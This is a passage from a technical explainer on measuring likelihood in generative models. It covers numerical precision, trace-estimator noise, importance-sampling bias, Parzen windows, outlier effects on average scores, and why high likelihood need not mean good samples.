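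Rounding also matters at this scale. LangFlow represents each 1,024-token text with 786,432 numbers, and one term in the likelihood formula averages half that many nats, about 393,000. Adjacent 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 0.03 nats apart, or 0.00003 nats per token. That is almost a quarter of the effect under test. Jiang and colleagues kept the model's state in 32-bit precision but computed selected sums in 64-bit.

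### Where the path starts

The likelihood computation for a diffusion model usually starts slightly after time zero. *Downsizing Diffusion Models for Cardinality Estimation* (2025) explains that, close to zero, the gradient the network must learn can grow too large for any network to approximate. The paper uses diffusion models to estimate how many rows of a database table match a query. It sets the cut-off by trial and error, starting with the smallest of four values between 1/1280 and 1/160 and raising it if the training error is too large. The best value rose with the number of dimensions.

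The cut-off changes what the score measures. *Probability flow ODEs in score-based and reflected diffusion models* (2026) gives an example in which one coordinate is Gaussian and $c$ others are always zero, so the data lie on a line. If the process stops while the noise still has variance $\delta$, the points spread around the line with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt\delta$. A smaller $\delta$ matches the data more closely, but the path from data back to noise then magnifies errors in proportion to $1/\sqrt\delta$.

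Lowering the cut-off $\delta$ also raises the density, just as narrowing a spike does. Making $\delta$ 100 times smaller adds 2.30 nats for each of the $c$ coordinates, so two models can differ by many nats simply because they use different cut-offs.

Dequantization noise bounds this growth for images, but any description of the score should still include the cut-off. *StAD* (2026), which trains a small network to replace the trace calculation, gives its formula for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in terms of the image at the cut-off time. The formula also adds 7 bits per dimension, because the paper scales pixel values to run from −1 to 1, which makes each of the 256 grey levels $2/256 = 2^{-7}$ wide. Leaving out that constant would change the score by more than twice Flow++'s score of 3.08.

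### Exploding inverses

Ordinary flows have no solver error, but they can fail through rounding. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, studied flows built from coupling blocks, which leave some values unchanged and use them to change the rest. An additive block adds a number to each value it changes. An affine block also multiplies by a scale, so its inverse divides by that scale, and dividing by a tiny scale magnifies any rounding error.

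Their toy example repeatedly multiplies a value by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. After nine such blocks, the outputs for inputs of 1 and 2 differ by one billionth, too little for 32-bit numbers near 0.137 to represent. The map is invertible in exact arithmetic, but the input can't be recovered from the stored output. Behrmann and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on the networks inside additive blocks, there is an overall limit on how much the blocks' inverses can magnify an error. They also proved that affine blocks have no such limit.

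They then measured the problem in Glow, an affine flow, by training it on CIFAR-10 and mapping images to noise and back. CIFAR-10 images came back with a mean error of 0.00006. For three kinds of random static, every image came back with infinite values, as did 37% of texture photographs and 25% of photographs of places. A Residual Flow, whose design limits how much it can stretch or squeeze space, never returned infinite values, but its mean error on CIFAR-10 was higher, at 0.03.

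Problems also appeared close to the training data. A flow trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, generated samples containing invalid pixels. Behrmann and colleagues searched within the dequantization noise around a training face and found inputs that the flow couldn't reconstruct. These are valid training inputs, since the uniform noise could have produced any of them.

These failures weren't apparent during training. Maximising likelihood discourages extreme squeezing, because the logarithm of a tiny stretch factor is very negative, but only around the training data. On CIFAR-10, an affine model that was unstable on its own samples scored 3.51 bits per dimension, while a stable additive one scored 3.55. An affine model with scales kept between 0.5 and 1 had no visible failures and scored 3.50, so stability didn't worsen the score in that comparison. Restricting the scales doesn't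 guarantee stability, however, since even the restricted version became unstable far from the data in a two-dimensional test.

Another remedy is to penalise large changes in output caused by small changes in input, in both the network and its inverse. Behrmann and colleagues tested this on an invertible image classifier. The reconstruction error fell from infinity to about 0.001, and training took 1.26 times as long. The penalty works only near the points where it is applied during training, so for a flow that has to score unfamiliar images, they recommend an architecture that limits these changes by design.

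### The reconstruction check

Mapping a point forward to noise and back is a test that takes little compute, and if the point doesn't return close to where it started, that is a good reason to investigate. In the ten-step Euler example, the first backward step sends $z$ to $z - 0.1 \times 10z = 0$, so every point comes back as zero. With 100 steps each way, a point at 1 comes back at 0.37, and with 1,000 it comes back at 0.90.

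A flow can pass this test perfectly and still give the wrong density. The implicit midpoint rule computes each step from the velocity halfway between the step's start and end. In the same example, it multiplies distances by exactly 3 per step, and running it backwards divides them by exactly 3, so every point returns to where it began. The log of the actual stretch is $10 \ln 3 \approx 10.99$, but the integrated trace is still 10. The computed log-density is therefore 0.99 nats too low, and the density integrates to 0.37. Passing shows only that the computed map can be undone at the points tested. The trace may still not match the map, and other points may fail, as Glow's results on unfamiliar images show.

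A flow that isn't numerically invertible can still give accurate likelihoods, although Behrmann and colleagues argue that these likelihoods are meaningless because the change-of-variables formula no longer applies. Scoring a point uses only the forward map, and in the nine-block example both that map and its log-determinant, −20.7 nats, are accurate. The score is therefore close to what exact arithmetic would give, even though the computer can't reliably generate samples from the distribution it describes. *Embracing the chaos* (2023) similarly argues that in long flows, a computed path may quickly leave the exact path from the same starting point but stay close to another exact path, so quantities computed from it can remain accurate.

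A more direct check is to tighten the solver's tolerance until the score stops changing, though Jiang and colleagues warn that agreement between two settings doesn't bound the error. Artificial data allows a firmer test, because its entropy is known and no density that integrates to one can have a lower negative log-likelihood on average. Ng and colleagues used narrow Gaussian clouds on high-dimensional tori, spaces in which every coordinate is an angle. The lowest possible negative log-likelihood was −0.1905 nats per dimension. In 400 dimensions the computed value for RG-VFM was −1.198, about 400 nats per point below that minimum. Its error had the opposite sign on the sphere, and Ng and colleagues say they can't predict the sign. Several scores from the original RFM paper also fell below the minimum, and they suspect the random trace estimates were the cause.

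## Noise and bias when a likelihood is estimated

Solver error is the same on every run, but many likelihood calculations also use random numbers, so their scores vary between runs. A larger test set reduces this random error if it is zero on average. However, taking the logarithm of a noisy estimate biases the score downwards, and more test data doesn't remove that bias. Even with exact likelihoods, the average score depends on which points are in the test set.

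### Random trace estimates

The log-density of a continuous flow includes the integrated trace of $J$, the Jacobian of the velocity. An exact trace in $d$ dimensions takes $d$ backward passes through the network, each of which computes the gradient of a single number. Hutchinson's estimator, a method from 1989, takes one. It uses a probe, which is a random vector $\epsilon$ whose entries are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability:

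$$\epsilon^\top J \epsilon = \sum_i J_{ii}\,\epsilon_i^2 + \sum_{i<j} (J_{ij} + J_{ji})\,\epsilon_i \epsilon_j$$

Every $\epsilon_i^2$ equals 1, so the first sum is exactly the trace. The products $\epsilon_i\epsilon_j$ are +1 and −1 equally often, so the second sum is zero on average. Products for different pairs are also uncorrelated, so the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\epsilon^\top J \epsilon) = \sum_{i<j} (J_{ij} + J_{ji})^2$$

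and averaging $m$ independent probes divides it by $m$. To avoid computing $J$ itself, Lu takes the dot product of the velocity with $\epsilon$, backpropagates that one number to get $J^\top\epsilon$, and takes the dot product with $\epsilon$ again.

For example, suppose $J$ is a 2-by-2 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. Its trace is 2. The estimate is 3 when the two signs agree and 1 when they differ, so it is correct on average, but each estimate is off by 1.

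Only the off-diagonal entries add noise. For a diagonal matrix, one probe gives the exact trace, as *Improved bounds on sample size for implicit matrix trace estimators* (2013) points out. One probe is also exact if the off-diagonal entries cancel in pairs, as they do for a rotation. Gaussian probes, which Lu describes as a standard choice, are noisier because $\epsilon_i^2$ also varies, which adds $2\sum_i J_{ii}^2$ to the variance.

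Researchers disagree about whether this noise matters. *Efficiently Access Diffusion Fisher* gives a minimum of 351 network evaluations for an error below 10% with 90% probability. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, that would take one or two minutes for a single trace and about 20 minutes for a 20-step likelihood. But Lu says that one probe per data point is common and that the noise has a negligible effect.

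The figure of 351 comes from a formula, not an experiment. The formula is by Skorski (2020), in *A Modern Analysis of Hutchinson's Trace Estimator*, and gives a number of probes for a relative error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$:

$$n = \frac{2\left(1 - \tfrac{8}{3}\varepsilon\right)\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

With both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at 0.1, this is about 338. Skorski gives it as enough for every symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues, so a particular matrix may need fewer.

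The number of probes needed depends on the matrix. In 3,072 dimensions, a matrix that projects onto half of the directions has a trace of 1,536, and the standard deviation from one probe is at most 55, or 3.6% of the trace. A matrix that projects onto a single direction, spread evenly over all the coordinates, has a trace of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41, or 141%. Using 351 probes is far more than the first matrix needs but too few for the second, where their average falls within 10% of the trace only about 81% of the time. Reaching 90% takes about 540 probes, so the formula isn't a safe guarantee either. Its minus sign is probably a mistake, since one of Skorski's lemmas has a plus there, and with a plus the formula gives 583. The Jacobian of a flow can also have a trace close to zero, in which case a relative error means little.

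Lu ignores the noise because training by gradient descent tolerates noisy gradients. That reason doesn't apply to evaluation, but in an average score the noise mostly cancels. Suppose one probe gives each CIFAR-10 image an error with a standard deviation of 100 nats. Over 10,000 test images with independent probes, the average has an error of about 1 nat, or 0.0005 bits per dimension. The trace is an additive term in the log-density, so noise in its estimate doesn't bias the average. For a single image, however, the error is still 100 nats, or 0.05 bits per dimension. *Efficiently Access Diffusion Fisher* is about scoring individual images, where the noise can be a real problem. Using the same probe for every test image also loses the benefit of averaging, because the errors may all have the same sign.

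*Efficiently Access Diffusion Fisher* instead trains a second network to predict the trace in one evaluation. On a two-dimensional chessboard pattern, its predictions were within 3% to 6% of the trace for the true noised data, while the exact trace of the original network was off by 6% to 71%. But the formula for a flow's density uses the trace of the model's own velocity, even where that velocity is wrong, so a trace closer to that of the true data can give a less accurate estimate of the model's likelihood.

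### Reducing the noise with Hutch++

Noise is worst when a few directions account for most of the trace, as in the single-direction example. In *Optimal Stochastic Trace Estimation in Generative Modeling*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) expect this to be common because high-dimensional data often have low-dimensional structure. Like earlier methods, theirs uses one probe for the whole path from data to noise, so the probe's errors can accumulate.

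Their remedy is Hutch++, an estimator from 2021 that handles the dominant directions separately. It multiplies the matrix by some random vectors and turns the results into a set of perpendicular directions $Q$, which tend to line up with the largest eigenvalues. It then splits the trace in two:

$$\mathrm{tr}(A) = \mathrm{tr}(Q^\top A Q) + \mathrm{tr}\big((I-QQ^\top)A(I-QQ^\top)\big)$$

The first part is small enough to compute exactly. Only the second part needs Hutchinson's estimator, which has less variance there because the largest eigenvalues have mostly been removed.

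For a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues, Liu and colleagues bound the variance of each method after $m$ matrix–vector products. As a fraction of the squared trace, the bound is $2/m$ for Hutchinson's estimator and $18/(m(m-3))$ for Hutch++, which is lower once $m$ is above 12. To guarantee a standard deviation of at most 10% of the trace, Hutchinson's estimator needs 200 products and Hutch++ needs 44.

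Hutch++ does not help with only one or two probes per image. Finding new directions at every solver step also takes a lot of computation, so Liu and colleagues reuse the same $Q$ for several steps, assuming that the Jacobian changes slowly. They aimed to improve training, but the estimator is also unbiased at test time. The variance bounds are less certain to apply, since a flow's Jacobian may be asymmetric or have negative eigenvalues.

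### The logarithm of a noisy average

Latent-variable models have a different problem. The likelihood of $x$ is an integral over the hidden variables $z$:

$$q(x) = \int q(x \mid z)\,q(z)\,dz$$

Importance sampling estimates it by drawing $K$ hidden values from some convenient distribution $r$, called the proposal, and averaging their weights:

$$\hat q(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{q(x \mid z_k)\,q(z_k)}{r(z_k)}$$

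Dividing by $r(z_k)$ corrects for how often the proposal picks each value, so $\hat q(x)$ is right on average. Its logarithm is too low on average, by Jensen's inequality. Bengio, Yao and Cho (2014) proved this for an estimator of this kind in *Bounding the Test Log-Likelihood of Generative Models*.

To find the size of the bias, write $\hat q(x) = q(x)(1+\eta)$. The relative error $\eta$ has mean zero and variance $v/K$, where $v$ is the variance of a single weight divided by $q(x)^2$. Expanding the logarithm gives $\ln(1+\eta) = \eta - \eta^2/2 + \dots$, and averaging both sides gives

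$$\mathbb{E}[\log \hat q(x)] \approx \log q(x) - \frac{v}{2K}$$

If $v$ is 100, 1,000 draws leave a bias of about 0.05 nats, and 5,000 draws leave about 0.01. The approximation only works when $K$ is well above $v$. Suppose only one hidden value in 10,000 could have produced an image, and the proposal draws every value with equal probability. Then $v$ is about 10,000, and 99% of runs with 100 draws include no such value, so their estimated log-likelihood is minus infinity or very low.

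A VAE has an encoder, a network that outputs a distribution over likely hidden values for an image, and using this distribution as the proposal makes $v$ much smaller. With $K=1$, the average log-weight is the lower bound that VAEs maximise in training, and using more draws tightens this bound.

Averaging over test images doesn't remove this bias, because it has the same sign for every image. The bias also differs between models, so it can change their ranking. Bengio and colleagues estimated log-likelihoods for three older kinds of neural network on black-and-white images of handwritten digits. They drew hidden values from each model with a Markov chain, which changes the values a little at a time, and kept every hundredth state. The table compares the results, in nats, with estimates from annealed importance sampling, a more careful method.

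| Model | 10,000 draws | 150,000 draws | Annealed importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep belief network | −446 | −325 | −57 |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | −233 | −170 | −64.1 |
| Deep Boltzmann machine | −173 | −132 | −76.5 |

The order is exactly reversed. Bengio and colleagues attribute part of the gap to Markov chains that move slowly between different kinds of digit, which they say is a particular problem for well-trained models. A restricted Boltzmann machine with only five hidden units was much easier to estimate. The estimate from 30,000 draws was −180.71, and the exact value was −180.24.

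### Annealed importance sampling

A single jump from a broad proposal to the few hidden values that explain an image usually misses. Annealed importance sampling replaces it with thousands of small steps. Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, used the sequence

$$f_t(z) = q(z)\,q(x \mid z)^{\beta_t}$$

where $\beta_t$ rises from 0 to 1. At 0, the image has no influence on the hidden values. At 1, it has its full influence. Each run starts with a random $z$ and a weight of 1. At every step, the method multiplies the weight by $f_t(z)/f_{t-1}(z)$ and then moves $z$ with a random procedure that leaves the distribution for $f_t$ unchanged. The final weight equals $q(x)$ on average, and because neighbouring distributions are so similar, it varies far less than an ordinary importance weight.

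The logarithm is still too low on average, and it is rarely much too high. The probability of overestimating $\log q(x)$ by more than $b$ nats is below $e^{-b}$, which is 0.7% for 5 nats. Bengio and colleagues, however, warn that annealed importance sampling tends to overestimate the likelihood. Both can be right, because the method estimates different things for different models. For a VAE or a GAN, it estimates the likelihood itself. For a restricted Boltzmann machine, it estimates the constant by which the model divides to make its probabilities add up to 1, so an estimate that is too low makes the likelihood too high.

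Wu and colleagues checked the error by running the method backwards from a hidden value. If that value is drawn from its exact distribution given the image, the reverse run gives an unbiased estimate of $1/q(x)$, which leads to an upper bound on the log-likelihood. No such draw is available for a real photograph, but when the model generates an image, the hidden value it used is an exact draw for that image. The gap between the two bounds therefore limits the error on generated images. It is only indirect evidence about the error on real images, whose hidden values may be harder to infer.

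The experiments used MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits. Wu and colleagues trained a VAE, a GAN and a moment-matching network, which learns by making average similarities among its samples match those in the data. They trained one version of each with 10 hidden variables and another with 50. For most estimates they ran 16 chains of 10,000 intermediate distributions, with 10 small moves at each, or 1.6 million moves per image. They checked the bounds on 1,000 generated images per model.

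VAEs scored several hundred nats higher than the other two types of model, although an older method based on Parzen windows had given all three about the same score. Three GANs whose samples were hard to tell apart by eye scored 328.7, 543.5 and 625.5 nats. The bound computed with a VAE's encoder was reasonably accurate, but Wu and colleagues found that it could also mislead in some cases.

A GAN has no density, so these scores are for an altered model that adds Gaussian noise of a fixed width to every generated image. Wu and colleagues gave the VAEs fixed-width noise too, to make the comparison fair. A VAE that could learn the width for each pixel scored at least 2,200 nats, partly because it could learn that pixels at the edge are always close to zero. This gain reflects log-likelihood's usual reward for narrow spikes of density, and it is much larger than the differences between the GANs.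 *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* (2024) applied annealed importance sampling to newer GANs, which again gives a lower bound that tightens with more intermediate distributions.

### Parzen windows

For models without a likelihood, researchers long used a simpler method. They generated $m$ samples $s_1,\dots,s_m$, placed a Gaussian bump of width $\sigma$ on each, and scored the test data under the resulting density:

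$$\hat q_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathcal{N}(x;\, s_i,\, \sigma^2 I)$$

This is a Parzen window estimate, or kernel density estimate. Researchers usually chose the kernel width $\sigma$ that scored best on validation data, and Theis and colleagues report that the usual number of samples was 10,000.

Wu and colleagues point out that this is importance sampling with the model's own hidden-variable distribution as the proposal. It therefore has the same downward bias, and $v$ becomes very large in many dimensions. For example, with 36 independent Gaussian coordinates and a window half as wide as the data's standard deviation, $v$ is about $3.5 \times 10^{13}$ at a point one standard deviation from the mean in every coordinate. Keeping the bias small there requires well over ten trillion samples. A wider window requires fewer samples but blurs the density more.

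Theis and colleagues tested Parzen window estimates on CIFAR-10 patches of only 6 by 6 pixels. They fitted a Gaussian to the patches, so they knew the model's exact log-likelihood and could compare the estimate with it. Even with a very large number of samples, the estimate was far from the exact value.

Theis and colleagues showed that Parzen estimates, besides being biased, rank models incorrectly. On MNIST, a stacked autoencoder scored 121 nats, an early diffusion model 220 and a GAN 225. Real training images, which are samples from the true distribution, scored 243, but a moment-matching network combined with an autoencoder scored 282. They also grouped the training images with k-means, an algorithm that finds cluster centres, and used 10,000 centres as a "model". Random draws from those centres scored 313, the highest of all.

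The k-means model can produce only 10,000 fixed images, so its actual log-likelihood on new images is minus infinity. The centres score well because a Parzen window estimate is higher when samples are close to test images, and an average of several similar digits is usually closer to a new digit than a real digit is. If the images in a cluster vary around its centre with variance $s^2$ per pixel, the average squared distance per pixel from a new image in that cluster is $s^2$ to the centre and $2s^2$ to another image in the cluster.

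Theis and colleagues advise against Parzen windows unless an application specifically requires that score. The comparison by Wu and colleagues supports this advice. For most of their models, annealed importance sampling was about a hundred times more accurate than Parzen windows, and the error of the Parzen estimates was larger than the differences between the models.

### Test points that dominate the average

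Even when every likelihood is exact, a few points can determine the average, because a log-likelihood has no lower limit. The test set of MINIBOONE, the table of neutrino measurements, has 3,648 rows. If a model scores 1,000 nats lower on one row, its average falls by 0.27 nats, more than the 0.10 nats separating three published flows on this table.

*Scalable Logistic Gaussian Process Density Regression with Kinetic Langevin Sampling* (Paulin, Jung and Benczúr, 2026) compares models that predict a galaxy's redshift, a measure related to its distance, from its brightness in a few colours. One of them, TabPFN-3.5, is a large pretrained network for tables that divides the range of redshifts into bins and gives a probability for each. Limited numerical precision turned some of the tiny probabilities into exact zeros. Giving every bin a floor of about seven billionths changed the score of just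 one galaxy out of 50,000 in one test set, but it raised TabPFN's average by 0.014 nats, so that galaxy's score must have risen by about 680 nats. On average, TabPFN was 0.011 nats behind the model the paper proposes, so without the floor the gap on that test set would have been more than twice as large.

The floor was a reasonable fix in this case. Paulin and colleagues also recomputed the probabilities in higher precision. The log-probabilities of single galaxies changed by up to 1.9 nats, but the average changed by at most 0.00004 nats.

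### Clamping, medians and paired differences

Clamping replaces every likelihood below a threshold with the threshold itself. This can repair rounding errors, but a high threshold also reduces the penalty for real model errors. Kégl, Hurtado and Thomas (2021), in *Model-Based Micro-Data Reinforcement Learning*, clamped likelihoods at 0.00000147 because a few very poor predictions dominated the scores of their models of a simulated pendulum. At that threshold, no test point can score below −13.4 nats. Suppose a value occurs in one record in 1,000 and a model gives it zero probability. The ordinary score is minus infinity, but the clamped score is only about 0.006 nats below that of the correct model. If the value is rarer than the threshold, the clamped score doesn't penalise the omission at all. For continuous data, the effect of a threshold also depends on the units. Kégl and colleagues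 therefore reported the share of test points below the threshold as a separate score, which at least keeps the failures visible.

Leaving out points with zero density has a similar effect. When Paulin and colleagues tested their model on more distant galaxies than it was trained on, 26 of 74,642 galaxies in one sample had redshifts beyond the range the model allowed. The model gave these galaxies zero density, so its average log-likelihood was minus infinity. Its average was 0.033 nats below TabPFN's without those galaxies and 0.038 nats below with clamped scores for them. Paulin and colleagues report all three results and note that leaving out the galaxies favours their own model.

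A median is even less sensitive to outliers, but it can hide a model's failure on almost half of the data. Suppose 60% of the records lie in one interval and 40% in another, with a flat density in each. Compared with a model that matches this density, one that puts all its probability on the first interval gives every record there a log-likelihood 0.51 nats higher. The median is higher by the same amount, even though the model gives zero probability to 40% of the data. The median is useful for describing a typical record, but choosing models by it can favour those that miss minority groups of records.

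Two models usually give low scores to the same records, so subtracting their scores record by record cancels much of the noise while keeping the ordinary score. In the galaxy comparison, Paulin and colleagues repeated the split into training and test data four times. The two models' averages had standard deviations of 0.0028 and 0.0023 nats, but their difference had a standard deviation of only 0.0007. With independent test sets, it would have been about 0.0036. Pairing doesn't help when only one model gives an outlier a low score, because the other model's score doesn't cancel it.

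Error bars show how uncertain a score is without changing it. In the MINIBOONE example, the single bad row adds about 0.27 nats to the standard error, so a difference of 0.10 nats is not reliable. A common way to compute error bars is the bootstrap, which draws test records at random with replacement and recalculates the difference many times. For the galaxies, it gave an interval of 0.009 to 0.013 nats on one split. This interval reflects only the choice of test records. Paulin and colleagues repeated the training separately to see how much it affected the result.

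An error bar computed from a test set does not reflect rare records with very low likelihood if the test set contains none of them. If one record in 10,000 incurs a 1,000-nat penalty, about 69% of test sets with 3,648 records contain no such record, and their average log-likelihood is too high by 0.1 nats.

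## The argument that good likelihood and good samples can come apart

A log-likelihood can be well defined, exact and averaged over plenty of test data, and still be a poor guide to the quality of a model's samples. Theis and colleagues argued in 2015 that log-likelihood and sample quality are largely independent for high-dimensional data. They supported this with two artificial models, one with an excellent log-likelihood and terrible samples, and one with the reverse.

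### A model that outputs noise 99% of the time

Take a good image model and mix it with a bad one that produces only static:

$$q_{\text{mix}}(x) = 0.01\,q_{\text{good}}(x) + 0.99\,q_{\text{noise}}(x)$$

The mixture generates an image with the good model one time in 100 and outputs static otherwise. Theis and colleagues credit this construction to a 2015 workshop paper by van den Oord and Dambre.

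A density is never negative, so the noise term can only add to the total, and $q_{\text{mix}}(x)$ is at least $0.01\,q_{\text{good}}(x)$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log q_{\text{mix}}(x) \ge \log q_{\text{good}}(x) - \ln 100$$

This holds for every image, so the average score falls by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats. The other premise is that log-likelihoods grow with the number of pixels, while ln 100 stays fixed. For a 32-by-32 colour image, 4.61 nats is 0.002 bits per dimension, which rarely shows in scores reported to two decimal places. Even a model that produced one good image in a billion would lose only 20.7 nats, or just under 0.01 bits per dimension.

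The score changes so little because it averages over real images and never uses generated ones. The reverse KL divergence, which averages over the model's samples, would be very large for the mixture, but computing it requires the true density, which nobody has for photographs.

### A lookup table with good samples

The second model stores the training images and outputs one of them at random. Its samples are perfect photographs, but it assigns zero probability to any new image. Theis and colleagues also consider a softer version, a Parzen window estimate with a narrow bump on each stored image. If the bumps are narrow enough that the added noise is invisible, the samples still look excellent but the held-out log-likelihood is very poor.

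For example, suppose the stored image closest to a new photograph differs from it by 20 grey levels per colour value (root mean square). With bumps one grey level wide, the score is no better than 290 bits per dimension, while a model that treats all pixel values as equally likely scores 8. Widening the bumps to 20 grey levels improves the score to about 6.4 but makes the generated images visibly noisy.

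*Flow-GAN* (Grover, Dhar and Ermon, 2017) reports this trade-off on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Narrow bumps gave very high sample-quality scores but poor likelihoods, and widening them improved the likelihood but made the samples worse. At some widths the lookup table beat a flow trained as a GAN on both likelihood and sample quality, which is partly a reason to be wary of sample-quality scores that don't penalise copying.

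The lookup table can be detected only with held-out data, because its likelihood on the training set can be made arbitrarily high. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) points out that maximum likelihood, taken literally, favours memorisation. Models generalise because their architecture, capacity and training procedure keep them from reaching that solution.

Theis and colleagues also combine the two constructions by replacing the static in the mixture with the lookup table. Then 99% of the samples look like real photographs, and the score again falls by at most 4.61 nats. Any model can therefore be modified to produce realistic samples with almost no loss in likelihood.

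### When 4.61 nats is a lot

The argument needs many dimensions. On the six-column POWER table, where five years of progress added only 0.29 nats, a drop of 4.61 nats would put the mixture far behind. (The drop is smaller if the noise happens to resemble the data, but then the samples aren't as bad either.)

However, small amounts of contamination are a problem even in one column. Suppose a model of incomes is correct except that it gives one generated person in 1,000 an income of a billion euros. Its log-likelihood falls by 0.001 nats, while the average generated income rises by about a million euros.

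In high dimensions the drop is small but easy to detect if the good model is available for comparison. The two models' scores differ by almost exactly 4.61 nats on every image, so a few test images are enough. Without pairing the scores by image, the drop could be smaller than the sampling error. If log-likelihoods vary between images with a standard deviation of 1,000 nats, an average over 10,000 images has a standard error of 10 nats.

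This doesn't help much in practice, because evaluators don't have a noise-free version of the model they are testing. The difference in log-likelihood between two separately trained models also varies from image to image. Even a reliable difference of 4.61 nats could mean either that one model outputs noise or that it fits every image slightly less closely.

A stronger objection is that likelihood training is unlikely to produce such a mixture. Raising the good model's share from 1% to 2% gains 0.69 nats, so training would quickly increase the share if it were adjustable. Anyone who looked at ten samples would also notice the static. The mixture proves that a high likelihood doesn't guarantee good samples, but whether trained models do well on likelihood and badly on sample quality, or the reverse, is an empirical question.

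### Classifying images and filling in missing pixels

Theis and colleagues don't conclude that log-likelihood is a bad metric. They point out that the mixture may still work very well for tasks that start from a real image. Let $x$ be the visible part of an image and $y$ the thing to predict, such as a label or some missing pixels. By Bayes' rule, the mixture's prediction is

$$\alpha\,q_{\text{good}}(y \mid x) + (1-\alpha)\,q_{\text{noise}}(y \mid x)$$

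where $\alpha$ is the probability that $x$ came from the good model:

$$\alpha = \frac{0.01\,q_{\text{good}}(x)}{0.01\,q_{\text{good}}(x) + 0.99\,q_{\text{noise}}(x)} = \sigma\big(\ln q_{\text{good}}(x) - \ln q_{\text{noise}}(x) - \ln 99\big)$$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, which is close to 1 when $t$ is large. Suppose the good model scores 3.08 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, as Flow++ does, and the noise is uniform and so scores 8. The good model's log-likelihood is then higher by about 10,500 nats per image on average, and subtracting ln 99 ≈ 4.60 makes no practical difference. The noise gets almost no weight, so the mixture classifies the image just as the good model would.

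In ordinary sampling, no part of the image is given and $\alpha$ is 0.01. But given the top half of a photograph, the mixture would almost always fill in the bottom half as well as the good model does. It also compresses images nearly as well, using 6.6 more bits per image, which is less than one byte. A score that barely changes is therefore appropriate for completion and compression.

This reply also depends on the data being high-dimensional. In a small table where the good model's log-likelihood on a record is only 5 nats higher than the noise's, $\alpha$ is 0.60, so the noise contributes 40% of the prediction.

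### Why fitted models put probability where there is no data

A less artificial problem arises when a model is too simple for its data. Theis and colleagues fitted a single round Gaussian to data with several clusters. Maximising likelihood gave a wide Gaussian that covered all the clusters and the empty space between them. Minimising either MMD or the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead gave a Gaussian that fitted one cluster well and ignored other parts of the data.

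A model can have a higher likelihood than another but produce worse samples. In a one-dimensional example, half the data are in a cluster around −5 and half in a cluster around 5, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The Gaussian with the highest likelihood has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 5.02. Only 29% of its samples fall within 1.5 of either centre, compared with 99.7% of the data. A Gaussian fitted only to the cluster around 5 produces realistic samples nearly every time, but its average log-likelihood on the full dataset is −100.7 nats, compared with −3.03 for the wider Gaussian.

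Log-likelihood can penalise a model far more for missing part of the data, which can lower it by any number of nats, than for producing unrealistic samples. If a model is otherwise perfect but puts a share $m$ of its probability in empty regions, its log-likelihood falls by only $-\ln(1-m)$ nats. That is 0.69 nats when half of its samples are unrealistic and 4.61 nats when 99% are, as in the noise mixture.

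Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, give this as a reason why likelihood-trained image models can produce blurry samples. They fine-tune a trained model so that the ratio of its likelihood to that of a frozen copy distinguishes real images from the copy's output. This lowers the likelihood of images that the model generates too often. Fine-tuning cut the FID of EDM, a diffusion model from 2022, from 1.79 to 1.30 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.58 to 0.97 on 64-by-64 ImageNet. Each round took less than 1% of the original number of training epochs.

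With unlimited capacity, the basic version of this method has the same optimum as maximum likelihood, the true distribution. The gains are therefore consistent with limited capacity being the cause. They don't prove it, because the version used in practice has extra settings that can make the model favour the most typical images more than the true distribution does.

Better networks haven't removed the problem. *SCALE* (2026) notes that diffusion, autoregressive, masked and flow-matching models still produce worse images than those they were trained on when sampled without guidance. They rely on guidance to steer sampling towards more typical images.

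### The same flow trained in two ways

A flow has an exact likelihood and can also be trained as a GAN, so researchers can change only its training objective. Grover and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 and measured sample quality with the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier is confident about each generated image and the predicted labels are varied. Training the flow by likelihood gave 3.54 bits per dimension and an Inception score of 2.92. Training it as a GAN gave 8.53 and 5.76, so its samples were better but its likelihood was worse than that of uniform noise. Training on both objectives at once gave 4.21 and 3.90.

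On MNIST, the combined objective gave a log-likelihood about 8 nats higher than likelihood training did, and better samples than GAN training, so a trade-off between likelihood and sample quality isn't inevitable.

Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues got a similar result with celebrity faces in *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs* (2017). GAN training gave more coherent faces, but the likelihood again became worse than a uniform distribution's. All 19,867 validation images had low likelihoods, so a few outliers don't explain the result.

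The GAN-trained flow's own samples averaged −1.12 bits per dimension, so the density there was typically above 1. Danihelka and colleagues concluded that the flow had concentrated its probability in a region with almost no volume. A real face can be very close to such a region and still get a very poor score, so the flow's poor likelihood may reflect fine correlations between pixels more than the faces themselves. Wu and colleagues assumed fixed-width noise when they computed scores for GANs, so their scores would not show this effect.

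### Likelihood and FID in recent models

Likelihood and sample quality also diverge in newer diffusion models. *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) combines EDM, designed for sample quality, with VDM, a 2021 model trained for likelihood. To generate an image, the combined model uses EDM for the noisiest steps and then VDM for the rest. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for different switching points, and lower is better in both score columns.

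| Share of the noise schedule given to VDM | Bits per dimension | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None (EDM alone) | 3.21 | 2.02 |
| 10% | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| 30% | 2.63 | 2.01 |
| 50% | 2.62 | 2.82 |
| 80% | 2.63 | 7.67 |
| All (VDM alone) | 2.64 | 9.37 |

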